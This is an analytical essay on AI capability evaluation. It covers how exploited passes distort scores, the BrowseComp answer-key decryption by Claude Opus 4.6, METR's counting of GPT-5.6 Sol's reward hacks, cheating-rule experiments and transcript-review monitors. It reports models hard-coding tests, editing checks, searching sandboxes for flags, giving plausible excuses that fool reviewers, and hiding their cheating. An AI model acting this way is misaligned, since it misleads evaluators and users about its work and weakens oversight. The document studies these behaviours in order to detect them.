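| The agent hard-codes three sorted lists | Write a sorting function | Read a test file and satisfy it |
| GPT-4o floods a server until it stops responding | Use a particular software flaw | Overload an unprotected server |
| A trained model wins approval for wrong answers | Answer questions about a long passage | Make a wrong answer convincing to hurried readers |
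| GPT-4.5 with a persona beats a person in the Turing test | Reason as well as a person | Pass for a person in a five-minute chat |

This approach risks counting every run as a success at something. For example, an agent that deletes a list it was asked to sort has shown that it can delete files. Someone who chooses the claim after seeing the result can always find one that fits, and a company with a product to sell has a motive to choose a flattering one. The usual scientific remedy is to state the claim before the run that tests it. If a run suggests a new claim, that is a reason to do another test designed for that claim.

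Claims also differ in how much evidence they need. If a government institute claims that a model can't get out of its sandbox, one escape refutes the claim, whether or not the model completed its assigned task. But if a developer claims that the model is a competent programmer, even a thousand hard-coded passes don't support the claim. The definition of capability used earlier, that a system would reliably succeed if it tried, is an intermediate case. A single exploit shows that the model can do something at least once, but is little evidence of how reliably it can do it.

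This is why the second view is most persuasive in tests for dangerous abilities. People who run such tests usually worry more about missing an ability than overrating one, so they have good reason to keep a record of a surprising exploit even after throwing out the score.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

A small calculation shows what a loophole does to the evidence. Suppose that before the test, someone thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a model is competent at the task. Competent models pass 90% of the time, and incompetent ones pass 10% of the time, by luck or because the check is imperfect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of competence after a pass is

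(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose the test has a loophole that raises the pass rate of incompetent models to 80%, while competent models still pass 90% of the time. The probability after a pass becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The pass has gone from strong evidence to almost none, although the competent models are as good as before. Repeating the leaky test is an inefficient remedy, because it would take 19 passes in a row to match one pass on the sound test, even if the passes were independent. Passes through a shared loophole aren't independent, because a model that has found it once will probably use it again.

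This calculation is for someone who sees only the score. If they also read the transcript and find that the model used the loophole, it is tempting to conclude that the model couldn't do the task. That would be a mistake, because a competent model may also take a shortcut. Suppose competent models pass honestly in 60% of runs and through the loophole in 30%, while incompetent models do so in 5% and 75%. The overall pass rates are still 90% and 80%, but the three possible observations now mean different things:

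| Observation | Competent models | Incompetent models | Probability of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by the intended route | 60% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Pass through the loophole | 30% | 75% | 0.29 |
| Fail | 10% | 20% | 0.33 |

With these numbers, a detected exploit is evidence against competence, but there is still a nearly 30% chance that the model could have done the task. That chance depends heavily on how often competent models cheat. If they used the loophole in only 5% of runs, the chance would be about 6%. If they used it as often as incompetent models did, the exploit would not be evidence either way, and the chance would stay at 50%.

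Evidence from real models is mixed on whether cheating means a model can't do the work. Gui found that models looked for leaked answers mostly on the hardest problems, which suggests that they cheat more when they can't solve the problem themselves. But in the *EvilGenie* experiments, Gemini rewrote a test script even though its solution was already correct. To find out whether a model is competent, an evaluator therefore has to test it again with the loophole closed. Anthropic did this in a case where the exploit was itself impressive.

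### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In early 2026, Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on it in a set-up where one copy of the model directed several others. The directing copy had no tools, but the others could search the web, open pages and run code.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model found a benchmark's answer key on two questions. The model first searched normally, in one case processing about 30 million tokens across sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself. The wording was so oddly specific that the model suspected someone had written the question for an exam or a benchmark. It also considered whether the question was unanswerable and meant to test whether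 an AI would admit that.

The model then went through the benchmarks it knew of, and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 sample questions and finding no match. Eventually it sent subagents to look for BrowseComp and for how its answers were protected. BrowseComp's developers had encrypted the answers with XOR, a simple method in which the same key scrambles and restores the text. The method and the key were in the benchmark's public source code, so the model wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it downloaded another copy from Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. On one question, it confirmed the decrypted answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, while on the other it submitted the answer directly.

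The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions but failed because of obstacles such as login requirements or a file in the wrong format. On four questions, the model completely abandoned its original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

Neither success is good evidence that the model can find obscure facts by following clues across the web, which is what BrowseComp is meant to test. Confirming the answer to the first question doesn't change this, because checking an answer is far easier than finding it. The runs also don't show any skill at breaking codes, despite the headline, because the key was public and the model only had to find and apply it.

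These runs do show that the model could, without anyone suggesting it, infer from the form of a question that it was being tested, identify the test, read someone else's source code to learn how the answers were stored, and get around an unexpected technical problem. They should count as strong evidence that the model can recognise an evaluation and that it can find protected information when the key is exposed.

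The Decoder reports that Anthropic had placed no restrictions on how the model could search, so it didn't treat the episode as an alignment failure. If cheating requires breaking a rule, the model might not have cheated. Either way, the passes don't measure what BrowseComp was designed to measure.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic used an improved detection method in March 2026 and found eleven questions that the multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways, including by means other than decrypting the key. It blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The model got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

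If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. Most of those marks would have been mistaken, because the model could answer eight of the questions without the leak. An exploited pass is closer to a missing measurement than to a failure, though anyone who publishes a single figure still has to count it as something, as METR must when it estimates time horizons. In the single-agent version, Anthropic found three such answers and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, so that version's corrected score of 83.73% may be slightly too low.

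Eleven questions are too few to estimate how often an exploit hides real competence in general. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the two questions with decrypted answers were among the eight. The model decrypted those answers after hundreds of failed searches, so it could easily have been unable to answer the two questions honestly.

### Do trivial loopholes show any skill?

The BrowseComp case is an unusually favorable example for the view that exploits are evidence of capability, because most exploits take much less skill. An agent that copies expected outputs from an open file has done nothing clever, and a model that replies with a colon has done even less. Critics can fairly say that this view treats every exploit as proof of skill, including those that required none.

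An exploit is evidence of skill only to the extent that less skilled models would have missed it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a model is skilled at finding loopholes, and that 95% of skilled models and 90% of unskilled ones would use a readable test file. Seeing a model use the file raises the probability only to 0.51. But if 40% of skilled models and 2% of unskilled ones would find and decrypt an answer key, seeing a model do so raises it to 0.95. Hard exploits can therefore be strong evidence of skill, even though not all exploits are.

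Evaluators therefore need a way to tell how much capability an exploit demonstrates. They could start by measuring how hard it is for a skilled human. Someone could give an experienced programmer the same task and tools, say nothing about the loophole, and time how long they take to find and use it. Copying from the open test file might take a minute. Finding the grader's answer in memory, as o3 did, would take most people much longer. The comparison is imperfect because models and people find different things hard. Searching through sources in twelve languages would exhaust a person, but the main limit for a model is the cost of running it. It would be better to time the parts of an exploit separately, so that evaluators don't mistake patience for insight.

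An exploit's difficulty is weak evidence of a model's capability if the model didn't find the exploit itself. An agent may repeat a trick that it read about in training, saw in a teammate's submission or received in its instructions. Researchers devised the null model's entire attack on AlpacaEval. The small Llama model that praised its own refusals had learned the trick in training, so it didn't have to discover anything during the test.

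Even in the BrowseComp case, the exploit's novelty is uncertain. Anthropic calls it the first documented case of a model working out which benchmark it was in, without being told, and then solving the benchmark itself. But BrowseComp came out in April 2025, and Anthropic trained the model on web data from as late as May 2025, so the model may have read about the benchmark, and perhaps about its encryption, during training. Recognising the benchmark from a single question would still be impressive, but less so than working everything out from scratch.

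The last check is whether the model can repeat the exploit on new evaluators that have a similar weakness but different details. This separates a general skill from a lucky fit with one flawed grader. It also addresses the worry that the claim was chosen to suit the result, because the claim comes before the new test. Jones and Bergen's Turing test work is a good model. They chose the persona prompt in an exploratory study, where it did best of five prompts, and then tried it on two new groups of people. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona 69% of the time among the undergraduates and 76% of the time on Prolific. The Llama model, which won 56% of its games overall, was less consistent, winning 65% on Prolific but only 45% among the undergraduates, who could ask about things that students at the same university would know.

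Human test-wiseness passes this check moderately well. The two versions of the test for health science students used different questions, and students' scores on them correlated at 0.68, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 39 students. A similar test for AI models would give each model a set of new graders with different hidden flaws, tell it to exploit them, and count how many it could. The instruction matters because a model that leaves a loophole alone may have chosen not to use it. Whether it would choose to exploit loopholes in later work is a separate question.

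On BrowseComp, 18 runs arrived at the same idea, but only two succeeded, both against the same answer key. The model is evidently prone to trying this. To find out whether it has a general ability, someone would have to run it on a benchmark that was released after its training and protects its answers differently.

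## How much does a score depend on how exploited successes are counted?

An evaluator who finds that a model passed some tasks by exploiting the evaluation can count those runs as failures or successes, or discard them. In Anthropic's BrowseComp test, this choice could change the score by only about one percentage point. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the same choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

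### Three ways to count

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 40 genuinely, passes 30 through an exploit and fails 30. The score is 40% if the evaluator counts the exploited passes as failures and 70% if it counts them as successes. Discarding them leaves 40 passes in 70 attempts, or 57%.

These figures differ because the runs don't show how many of the 30 exploited tasks the model could have solved honestly. If that share is q, the share of all 100 tasks that the model can solve is

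competence = 40% + 30% · q

Counting the exploited runs as failures assumes that q is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that q is 1. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the other 70, which makes q 40/70, or about 0.57. If the evaluator has found every exploit, competence is between 40% and 70%.

Discarding looks like the neutral choice, and it would be if exploits fell on tasks at random. But Gui's models looked for leaked answers mostly on the hardest problems. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are easy and half are hard, with these results:

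| Tasks | Genuine passes | Exploited passes | Failures | Pass rate after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Hard | 4 | 25 | 21 | 16% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

Discarding the exploited tasks removes 25 hard tasks and five easy ones, which makes the remaining test easier. If the model could solve the exploited tasks at the same rate as others of the same difficulty, it would solve four of the five easy ones and four of the 25 hard ones. Its competence would then be 48%, not 57%, and q would be about 0.27. Even 48% may be too high, because the model may have cheated specifically on the hard tasks it couldn't solve.

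A model that cheats out of habit, even on tasks it finds easy, would have a much higher q. Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns are a rare case in which q was measured, and it came to 0.73 (eight of eleven questions). Discarding those questions would have been equivalent to assuming a q of about 0.87, the model's pass rate on the others, though with so few reruns the difference could be chance.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

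METR reports a length of time instead of a percentage. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigns each task a length. Professionals attempt the task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

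The model then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger model has a higher α, and β is how far the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

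t = 2^(α/β)

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so the point where its curve drops to 50% depends mostly on the long tasks. As a simplified example, suppose a suite contains only one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and a model passes 90% of the one-hour tasks. If it passes half of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. If it passes 65% of them, the horizon is 18 hours, and if it passes 80%, about 280 hours.

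The last figure is so large because the curve is nearly flat. Success falls from 90% to 80% over three doublings of task length, which lowers the log-odds by only 0.81, or 0.27 per doubling. At that rate, the chance of success reaches 50% about five doublings beyond eight hours. The 280 hours is an extrapolation, since the model never attempted a task longer than eight hours.

A few runs can make this difference. With ten eight-hour tasks and six runs at each, going from 65% to 80% takes nine more passes out of 60. Runs at the same task tend to have the same result. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A loophole in a single long task could therefore easily add six of the nine passes.

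Real long tasks are scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's earlier data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. METR has since enlarged the suite, but models have also improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are still far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the figures for how long they take humans are more often guesses. METR, where Cotra works, had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

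METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve to each one. If a sample leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, the horizon comes out very long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

The choice of how to count exploited runs therefore affects a time horizon more than it affects a pass rate. Suppose the 100 runs in the first example were all on eight-hour tasks, and the model also passes 90% of one-hour tasks honestly:

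| Treatment of exploited runs | Pass rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 5.8 hours |
| Discard | 57% | 10.9 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 29.5 hours |

The highest pass rate is less than twice the lowest, but the longest horizon is about five times the shortest.

### From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts cheating as failure. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them after reading the records. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. It also lowered the upper end of its confidence interval from ten hours to six. METR's conclusions about risk would have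 been the same either way.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR published three estimates of its horizon:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

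According to Transformer, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Transformer compares the gap between them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

METR did not accept any of the three as a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure. Like the 280 hours in the simplified example, it comes from extending a curve well past the data. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

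METR also rejected 11.3 hours, even though this estimate came from its usual method and had the narrowest interval. The interval reflects which tasks are in the suite, but not whether METR missed some of the cheating or whether the model could have done some of the exploited tasks honestly. Missed cheating would make the estimate too high, while counting tasks the model could have done honestly as failures would make it too low. The monitor used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models, but a new model may find tricks that a monitor doesn't detect. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have given a different horizon.

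The gap between 11.3 and 71 hours doesn't show that Sol could have done the exploited tasks honestly. A time-horizon curve accounts for task length, so discarding long runs biases it somewhat differently from how it biases a plain pass rate. But if Sol cheated on the harder tasks of a given length, the remaining ones would make it look more capable than it is. And with so few long tasks left, we have little evidence of where its success rate starts to fall.

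METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol would allow full automation of AI research and development, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

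The benchmark scores came from the company being evaluated, and some of those passes may have been exploits too. But undetected exploits would normally make a model look stronger, so they are unlikely to explain why it looks unexceptional. The trend is weaker evidence, because it can't be used to detect a model that departs from the trend. METR acknowledged in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that it couldn't rule out such a break. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about Sol before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

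### Cheating compared with other sources of error

The treatment of cheating changed Sol's estimated time horizon by a factor of at least 24. Two analyses describe other, smaller sources of imprecision in time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

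Cheating is also harder to correct for because it varies from model to model. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is about twice as long as it should be, but the order of the models and the rate of progress stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a model that cheats often can move up or down relative to the others, depending on how METR counts its cheating. If newer models cheat more or less than older ones, the trend changes as well.

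### Which error costs more?

For a safety decision, understating a model's ability is usually more dangerous than overstating it. Suppose a government institute wants to restrict any model that can solve at least half of the 100 tasks in the first example. Counting exploits as failures gives 40%, so the model would appear safe. But its true competence is at least 50% if q is one third or more. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the institute should restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The institute could rely on the 40% figure only if it was at least 95% sure that q was below one third.

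METR avoided this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by checking the case least favourable to its conclusion. It counted every successful reward hack as a real success and removed seven tasks that seemed faulty. The horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. Evaluators don't need to estimate q when even the most generous count is below the danger level.

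The same check could not provide reassurance about Sol. In November 2025, METR had considered a horizon of up to 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. The most generous count put Sol's horizon at over 270 hours, and even the strictest count had an interval reaching 40 hours.

A company buying a coding agent has more to lose from overestimating the agent than from underestimating it, because it may pay for work the agent can't do. Counting exploits as failures gives this buyer a better guide, but the score can still be too favourable to the agent. An exploited success can do more harm than an ordinary failure because it can look like finished work and is often harder to notice.

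Suppose each task the agent completes is worth $400 to the buyer, and each obvious failure wastes $50 of someone's time. A task that only appears complete costs $1,000 to discover and repair later. If the agent behaves at work as it did in the 100 runs, the buyer's total is

40 × $400 − 30 × $50 − 30 × $1,000 = −$15,500

The buyer would instead expect a gain of $13,000 if they counted the exploited runs as ordinary failures, or $26,500 if they counted them as successes. They therefore need the number of exploited runs, not just a score that counts those runs as failures or successes.

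A 50% time horizon is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy a model, even when the model hasn't cheated. In a note for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warns that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

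### What METR does now

METR's time-horizon page describes a process much like the one it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them and decide whether to change the scores. METR publishes a horizon only if it is confident in the estimate. The page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without one. The last model METR added was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026.

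METR's assessments of newer Anthropic models rely less on its own task suite. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. METR couldn't establish a limit and said it would need more hard tasks to do so through testing alone.

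When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its main evidence included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based that judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one research task, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

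The change seems to have more to do with a shortage of hard tasks than with cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from later that month, still includes time horizons in its analysis, though its full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". Using many sources makes METR's conclusions less dependent on how it counts a few long runs. But each of the 212 benchmark scores, which METR received from the model's developer, also depends on whether someone looked for exploited passes and how they counted them.

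## How can an evaluation tell competence from exploitation?

An evaluator can close loopholes before a test and tell the agent what isn't allowed. Afterwards, they can read the transcripts, rerun suspicious tasks, or use a judge that is harder to fool. They can also build a test that an agent can pass only by cheating, which measures exploitation separately from competence.

### Closing loopholes in advance

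Hiding the test file is the obvious fix for the sorting test, because an agent can't hard-code expected outputs it can't see. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried this in *ImpossibleBench* on coding tasks they had altered so that no honest solution could pass. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on these tasks to almost zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks, presumably because tests contain details that a bug report leaves out.

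When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their honest scores recovered. Read-only access stopped most of the cheating by models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests. But an agent could still write special cases for the values it had read.

Another defence is to keep the scoring code where the agent can't reach it, though this doesn't protect the test answers. Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attacker that tried both to alter the scoring script and to read the test answers while training its model. When they scored the work with a clean outside copy of the script, the attacker gained nothing by altering the original but still read the answers in every run. When they blocked access to the answers instead, the attacker successfully altered the script in every run. Only the two defences together stopped it. Locking the scoring code made a typical run by an ordinary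 agent 25% to 31% longer.

Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up published solutions, and CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. On hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit a few approved sites, because they often have legitimate reasons to do so. An offline test may therefore underestimate what a model can do for a user who has a connection. Cutting off the internet also doesn't help if the answer is already on the machine. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

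These measures make a pass better evidence of competence, but they reveal less about an agent's propensity to cheat, because an agent that never had the chance hasn't shown that it wouldn't.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

Adding a rule to the instructions takes almost no effort, but a rule that is too broad can forbid legitimate methods. In an old prompt, CAISI told agents not to look up any more information about a software flaw. Taken literally, this prohibited them from downloading the program's source code to inspect it, which human researchers often do and which CAISI considered reasonable.

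At the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis tested how well such rules work. The study, published in July 2026, gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, with web access and up to 30 minutes for each. Every model attempted every challenge under three sets of instructions:

- The baseline had no rule about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution.
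- The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions, said that the test was monitored, and warned that a correct flag obtained by cheating would count as a failure.

This produced 1,518 transcripts, and the researchers audited each one. They excluded 23 from the analysis because Grok 4.20 mostly quit without doing anything when given the standard prompt.

| | Baseline | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
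|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passes without cheating | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Passes with cheating | 78 (15.4%) | 30 (6.2%) | 11 (2.2%) |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

With no rule, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the challenges without cheating. GPT-5.4 had the most inflated score, since only two of its ten passes were clean. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model that never tried to cheat, passed nothing at baseline.

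The severe prompt cut attempts to cheat by about three quarters, and the share of challenges solved without cheating rose. Some models could evidently solve challenges whose solutions they would otherwise have looked up.

Under the severe prompt, eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating. The number of runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which a model searched its own sandbox for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this under the severe prompt but not at baseline. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution, noted that it shouldn't read it, and continued working on the challenge. About 80 messages later, it read the solution and used it to get the flag.

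The prompts probably didn't increase cheating in any model. In a summary on Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis reports that they increased cheating in four models, but the full paper treats these increases as noise. Each model tried each challenge only once per prompt, and chance could change about four of its 23 results. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on seven challenges at baseline and 16 with the standard prompt. Its sessions with that prompt were unusually long, and the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

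The 26.1% probably underestimates competence. The audit counted a search for a published solution as cheating even if the search found nothing, so some "cheated" passes may have been the model's own work. The baseline also had no rule against searching, so some of that behaviour might not be cheating under a definition based on rule-breaking, such as AISI's.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of a rule depends on the task and the model. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues told models to stop and report the problem if the tests contradicted the instructions. On short programming problems, this rule cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, the same rule lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

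Letting agents give up worked better there. When they could submit a phrase that ended the task and asked for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Agents may sometimes have cheated because they had no other way to finish.

### Reading the transcripts

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how CAISI used language models to review old transcripts, because there were far too many for people to read. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and the intended solution. It reports any cheating it finds, with a reason, the relevant message numbers, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The system combines the scores of three different models, and CAISI's published results include only cases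 with an average confidence of at least 5.

CAISI began with overzealous reviewers that flagged, for example, any use of the internet. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the instructions. This order makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but will never see a case the reviewers missed. Supplying the intended solutions made the reviewers much more reliable on hacking challenges, where the answer may be hidden in a strange place and finding it can look like cheating. Published solutions can end up in training data, so CAISI suggests that developers share them only on request.

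CAISI's published rates are lower bounds because the reviewers can miss cases. If the confirmed cases are all real, then

reported rate = true rate × share of cases caught

CAISI's rate for its hacking benchmark CVE-Bench was 4.8%. If its reviewers caught only half of the cases, the true rate would be 9.6%. Averaging the reviewers' confidence scores can also hide a case that only one of them notices. If one reviewer gives a score of 9 out of 10 and the other two give a 2, the average is 4.3, and the case doesn't appear in the results.

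Researchers can measure the share of cheating a reviewer catches only if they know which runs involved cheating. Zhong and colleagues knew this because every pass on their altered tasks was an exploit. Their model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

A plausible excuse can fool a reviewer. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to make a program prefer a new setting to an outdated one, but an altered test required the opposite. The model did what the test required and said it was preserving backward compatibility. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4, accepted this explanation, although the change contradicted the task.

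Long transcripts are also a problem. Kouremetis found that a model reviewer often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript in the study had about 111. The researchers therefore added a keyword search for text such as competition names and commands that read flag files. The model rechecked transcripts on which the two methods disagreed, and a person settled the remaining cases.

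Evaluators can't rely on asking the tested model whether it cheated, since the models in AISI's study often failed to mention their cheating. They also can't tell from a transcript that a model memorised a solution in training, because the model can simply write it down. Kouremetis checked the reports of seven developers and found that four published results on hacking ability, but none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating.

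### Tests that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench*, mentioned earlier, consists of impossible versions of common coding benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues had a language model change the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. If the right answer to a problem is 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. In a second version, the tests require both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the official fix and a submission that changed nothing both failed the new tests. They told the agents to follow the instructions when the tests conflicted with them, so the right response was to fail the tests.

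GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming problems with one changed value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one case, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a type of object that compared as equal to any string. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times it had been called and gave a different answer the second time.

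The pass-rate formula used earlier was score = p·t + (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of tasks truly solved. Here p is zero, so the score equals f. This measures exploitation much more cleanly than an ordinary benchmark can, but the score still reflects skill as well as propensity, because failed attempts at exploitation don't count.

There is little reason to expect this f, measured with contradictory tests, to be the same on ordinary tasks. An agent that faces contradictory tests has no honest way to pass, while one with a hard but fair task can keep working on it. Using the wrong f to correct the model's ordinary score can greatly change the result. Suppose a model scores 70% on the original tasks and the tests accept all correct work, so that t is 1. With an f of 0.54, the formula gives a true success rate of (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 35%. If f is only 0.05 on ordinary tasks,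 the true rate is about 68%.

The correction is even less reliable because cheating varies with task difficulty. Gui's models looked for leaked answers mostly on the hardest problems, whereas agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. These findings may be compatible, since Gui counted attempts and *ImpossibleBench* counted passes. Together, they suggest that an agent must understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it successfully.

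### Running the task again

Evaluators can estimate q, the share of exploited tasks that the model can really solve, by rerunning those tasks with the loophole closed. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp and got an estimate of eight out of eleven. The model must still be able to solve the tasks legitimately, so the rerun can block a leaked answer key but not the whole web, which the model needs for BrowseComp. Someone also has to read the new transcripts, because the model may find another loophole.

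A single rerun is noisy. In the Dreadnode study, about 19% of results changed between prompts even when the model hadn't cheated with either prompt. Evaluators should also rerun some honest passes for comparison. If a model passes only 80% of those again, then solving 73% of the exploited tasks is close to the best result one could expect.

The Kouremetis study is a rough kind of rerun that uses a rule instead of a technical fix. Its results suggest that q varies greatly from task to task. At baseline, three of the cryptography challenges accounted for 20 of the 78 cheated passes, and no model solved any of the three cleanly with the severe prompt. On a web challenge called frog-waf, all six baseline passes involved cheating, but five models solved it cleanly with the severe prompt.

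With the severe prompt, clean passes rose by 42 across all the challenges, but this doesn't show that 42 of the 78 cheated passes became honest ones. Two challenges had no cheated passes at baseline, yet clean passes on them rose from 11 to 26. Chance, or more effort in response to the prompt, must explain much of that increase.

### Debate instead of a single argument

A loophole in a program can usually be closed, but a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs different help. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

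In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both on the QuALITY dataset, which Wen and colleagues also used. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. The arguing models could read and quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were real.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
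|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 76% | 88% |

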